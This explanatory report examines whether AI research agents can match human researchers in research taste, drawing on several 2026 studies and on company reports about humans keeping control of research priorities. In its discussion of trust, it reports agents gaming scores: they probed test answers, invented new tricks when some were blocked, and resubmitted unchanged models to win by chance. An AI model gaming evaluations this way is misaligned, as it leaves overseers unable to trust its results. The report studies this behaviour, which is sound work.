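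Both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the agents had trouble deciding how much evidence was enough and what to do after a failure. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The other used small tests to rule out six approaches in its first 14 hours, and never changed course in the 110 hours that remained before its original deadline. Both left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

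The setup included an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and raised many of the problems that human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than redesigning the experiments. The AI systems were apparently better at recognising a weak study than at repairing it. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

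On *TasteVal*, Opus 4.8 came close to the best human experts at choosing experiments when it had a score to improve. Chen and colleagues' agents, which also used Opus 4.8, failed on problems where the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. This is good evidence that skill at choosing experiments for a score doesn't carry over well to such problems, though other differences, such as the need to write a whole paper, may have contributed to the failure.

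The sample is only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and the graders had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to deliver a paper and could not just report that they had failed, which may have encouraged the negative results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same faults, so they don't come from one model alone. Stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

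### The next step in a research session

Anthropic has compared models with its own researchers on the smaller decision of what to do next during an investigation. It examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to each of these moments and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice.

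Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic had selected moments when the human choice could be improved on, so these results don't show that the models choose better than people overall. Anthropic reports in a footnote that in a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

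If a model won 64% of comparisons at detours and 20% at other moments, it would match the researchers overall only if about 68% of moments were detours. That seems high for experienced researchers, though Anthropic doesn't say how common detours are.

Hindsight may also favour the model at the detours. The judge could see where the human's choice led, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so any problems with it never showed up. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because all the models faced the same moments and the same kind of judge. It suggests that newer models are getting better at making small research decisions within problems that researchers have already chosen.

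### What the companies report

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its researchers were running more experiments and giving agents more complex tasks, but that people "still set our research priorities". According to Fortune (2026), the company added that people judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. In mid-August, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

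In an index published the same month, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This is consistent with people setting the priorities, since an agent can lead a project whose goal someone else chose. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and OpenAI's figures are also self-reported. Both companies benefit from appearing to move fast and to be in control.

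Kanke cites an outside risk assessment by METR of agents inside four leading AI companies. METR found no sign that any of the companies let agents decide its research agenda or budget. The assessment covers February and March 2026, before most of the rise in Anthropic's index.

### Whether judgment or trust keeps people in charge

These reports describe who chooses, but people could be keeping the choice either because models choose badly or because companies are unwilling to rely on them even when they choose well. If the main reason is that models choose badly, companies should hand over more of the choice as models improve. Better taste alone won't change much if the main reason is that companies are unwilling to rely on models.

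Anthropic mostly gives the first reason. It says Claude still lags well behind people in choosing goals, and that part of the human advantage is knowing which results to trust and when to give up. The two rejected papers support this, because the agents failed at those decisions.

There are also good reasons to distrust the agents. Wen and colleagues' agents found ways to raise their score without solving the problem. To learn the correct answer to a test example, an agent changed its prediction for that example alone and checked whether the score rose. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their two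 projects, where the agents dropped attractive claims when tests contradicted them.

Researchers could catch many of these tricks because the problems had known answers or fixed rules. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and three co-authors, argues that much safety research has neither. The results of such research could look convincing but contain serious errors that both people and agents miss, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. A company would then be confident that an unsafe system was safe. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it gives companies a reason to keep people in charge of safety questions until they can check the answers.

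Some of the decisions on OpenAI's list depend on accountability rather than taste. A company would probably leave the decision to deploy a system to people even if a model had excellent judgment, because someone has to answer for the consequences. It is less clear whether the choice of research question depends on taste or accountability. The available evidence suggests that models are still worse than people at making that choice, but no company has reported what it does when an agent proposes a better project than its staff.

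### How much work one person can direct

If people keep choosing the research direction, the value of AI copies depends on how many of them one person can usefully direct. That number seems large when there is a trustworthy score. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them. Chen and colleagues' agents produced more methods than anyone could check by rerunning them. Each agent therefore had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, and an AI monitor rejected the method if the code didn't match the description.

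Without a score, someone has to read the work closely. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two projects because each review needed an expert on the exact question and took days. A researcher who had to check every project this carefully could direct only a few agents at a time. Fortune reports that a few users seem comfortable working with many agents, while most use them sparingly.

Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in safety research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations on which agents can improve their results without exploiting flaws. Designing such an evaluation requires deciding what counts as progress on the research question, and people made that decision in all three studies.
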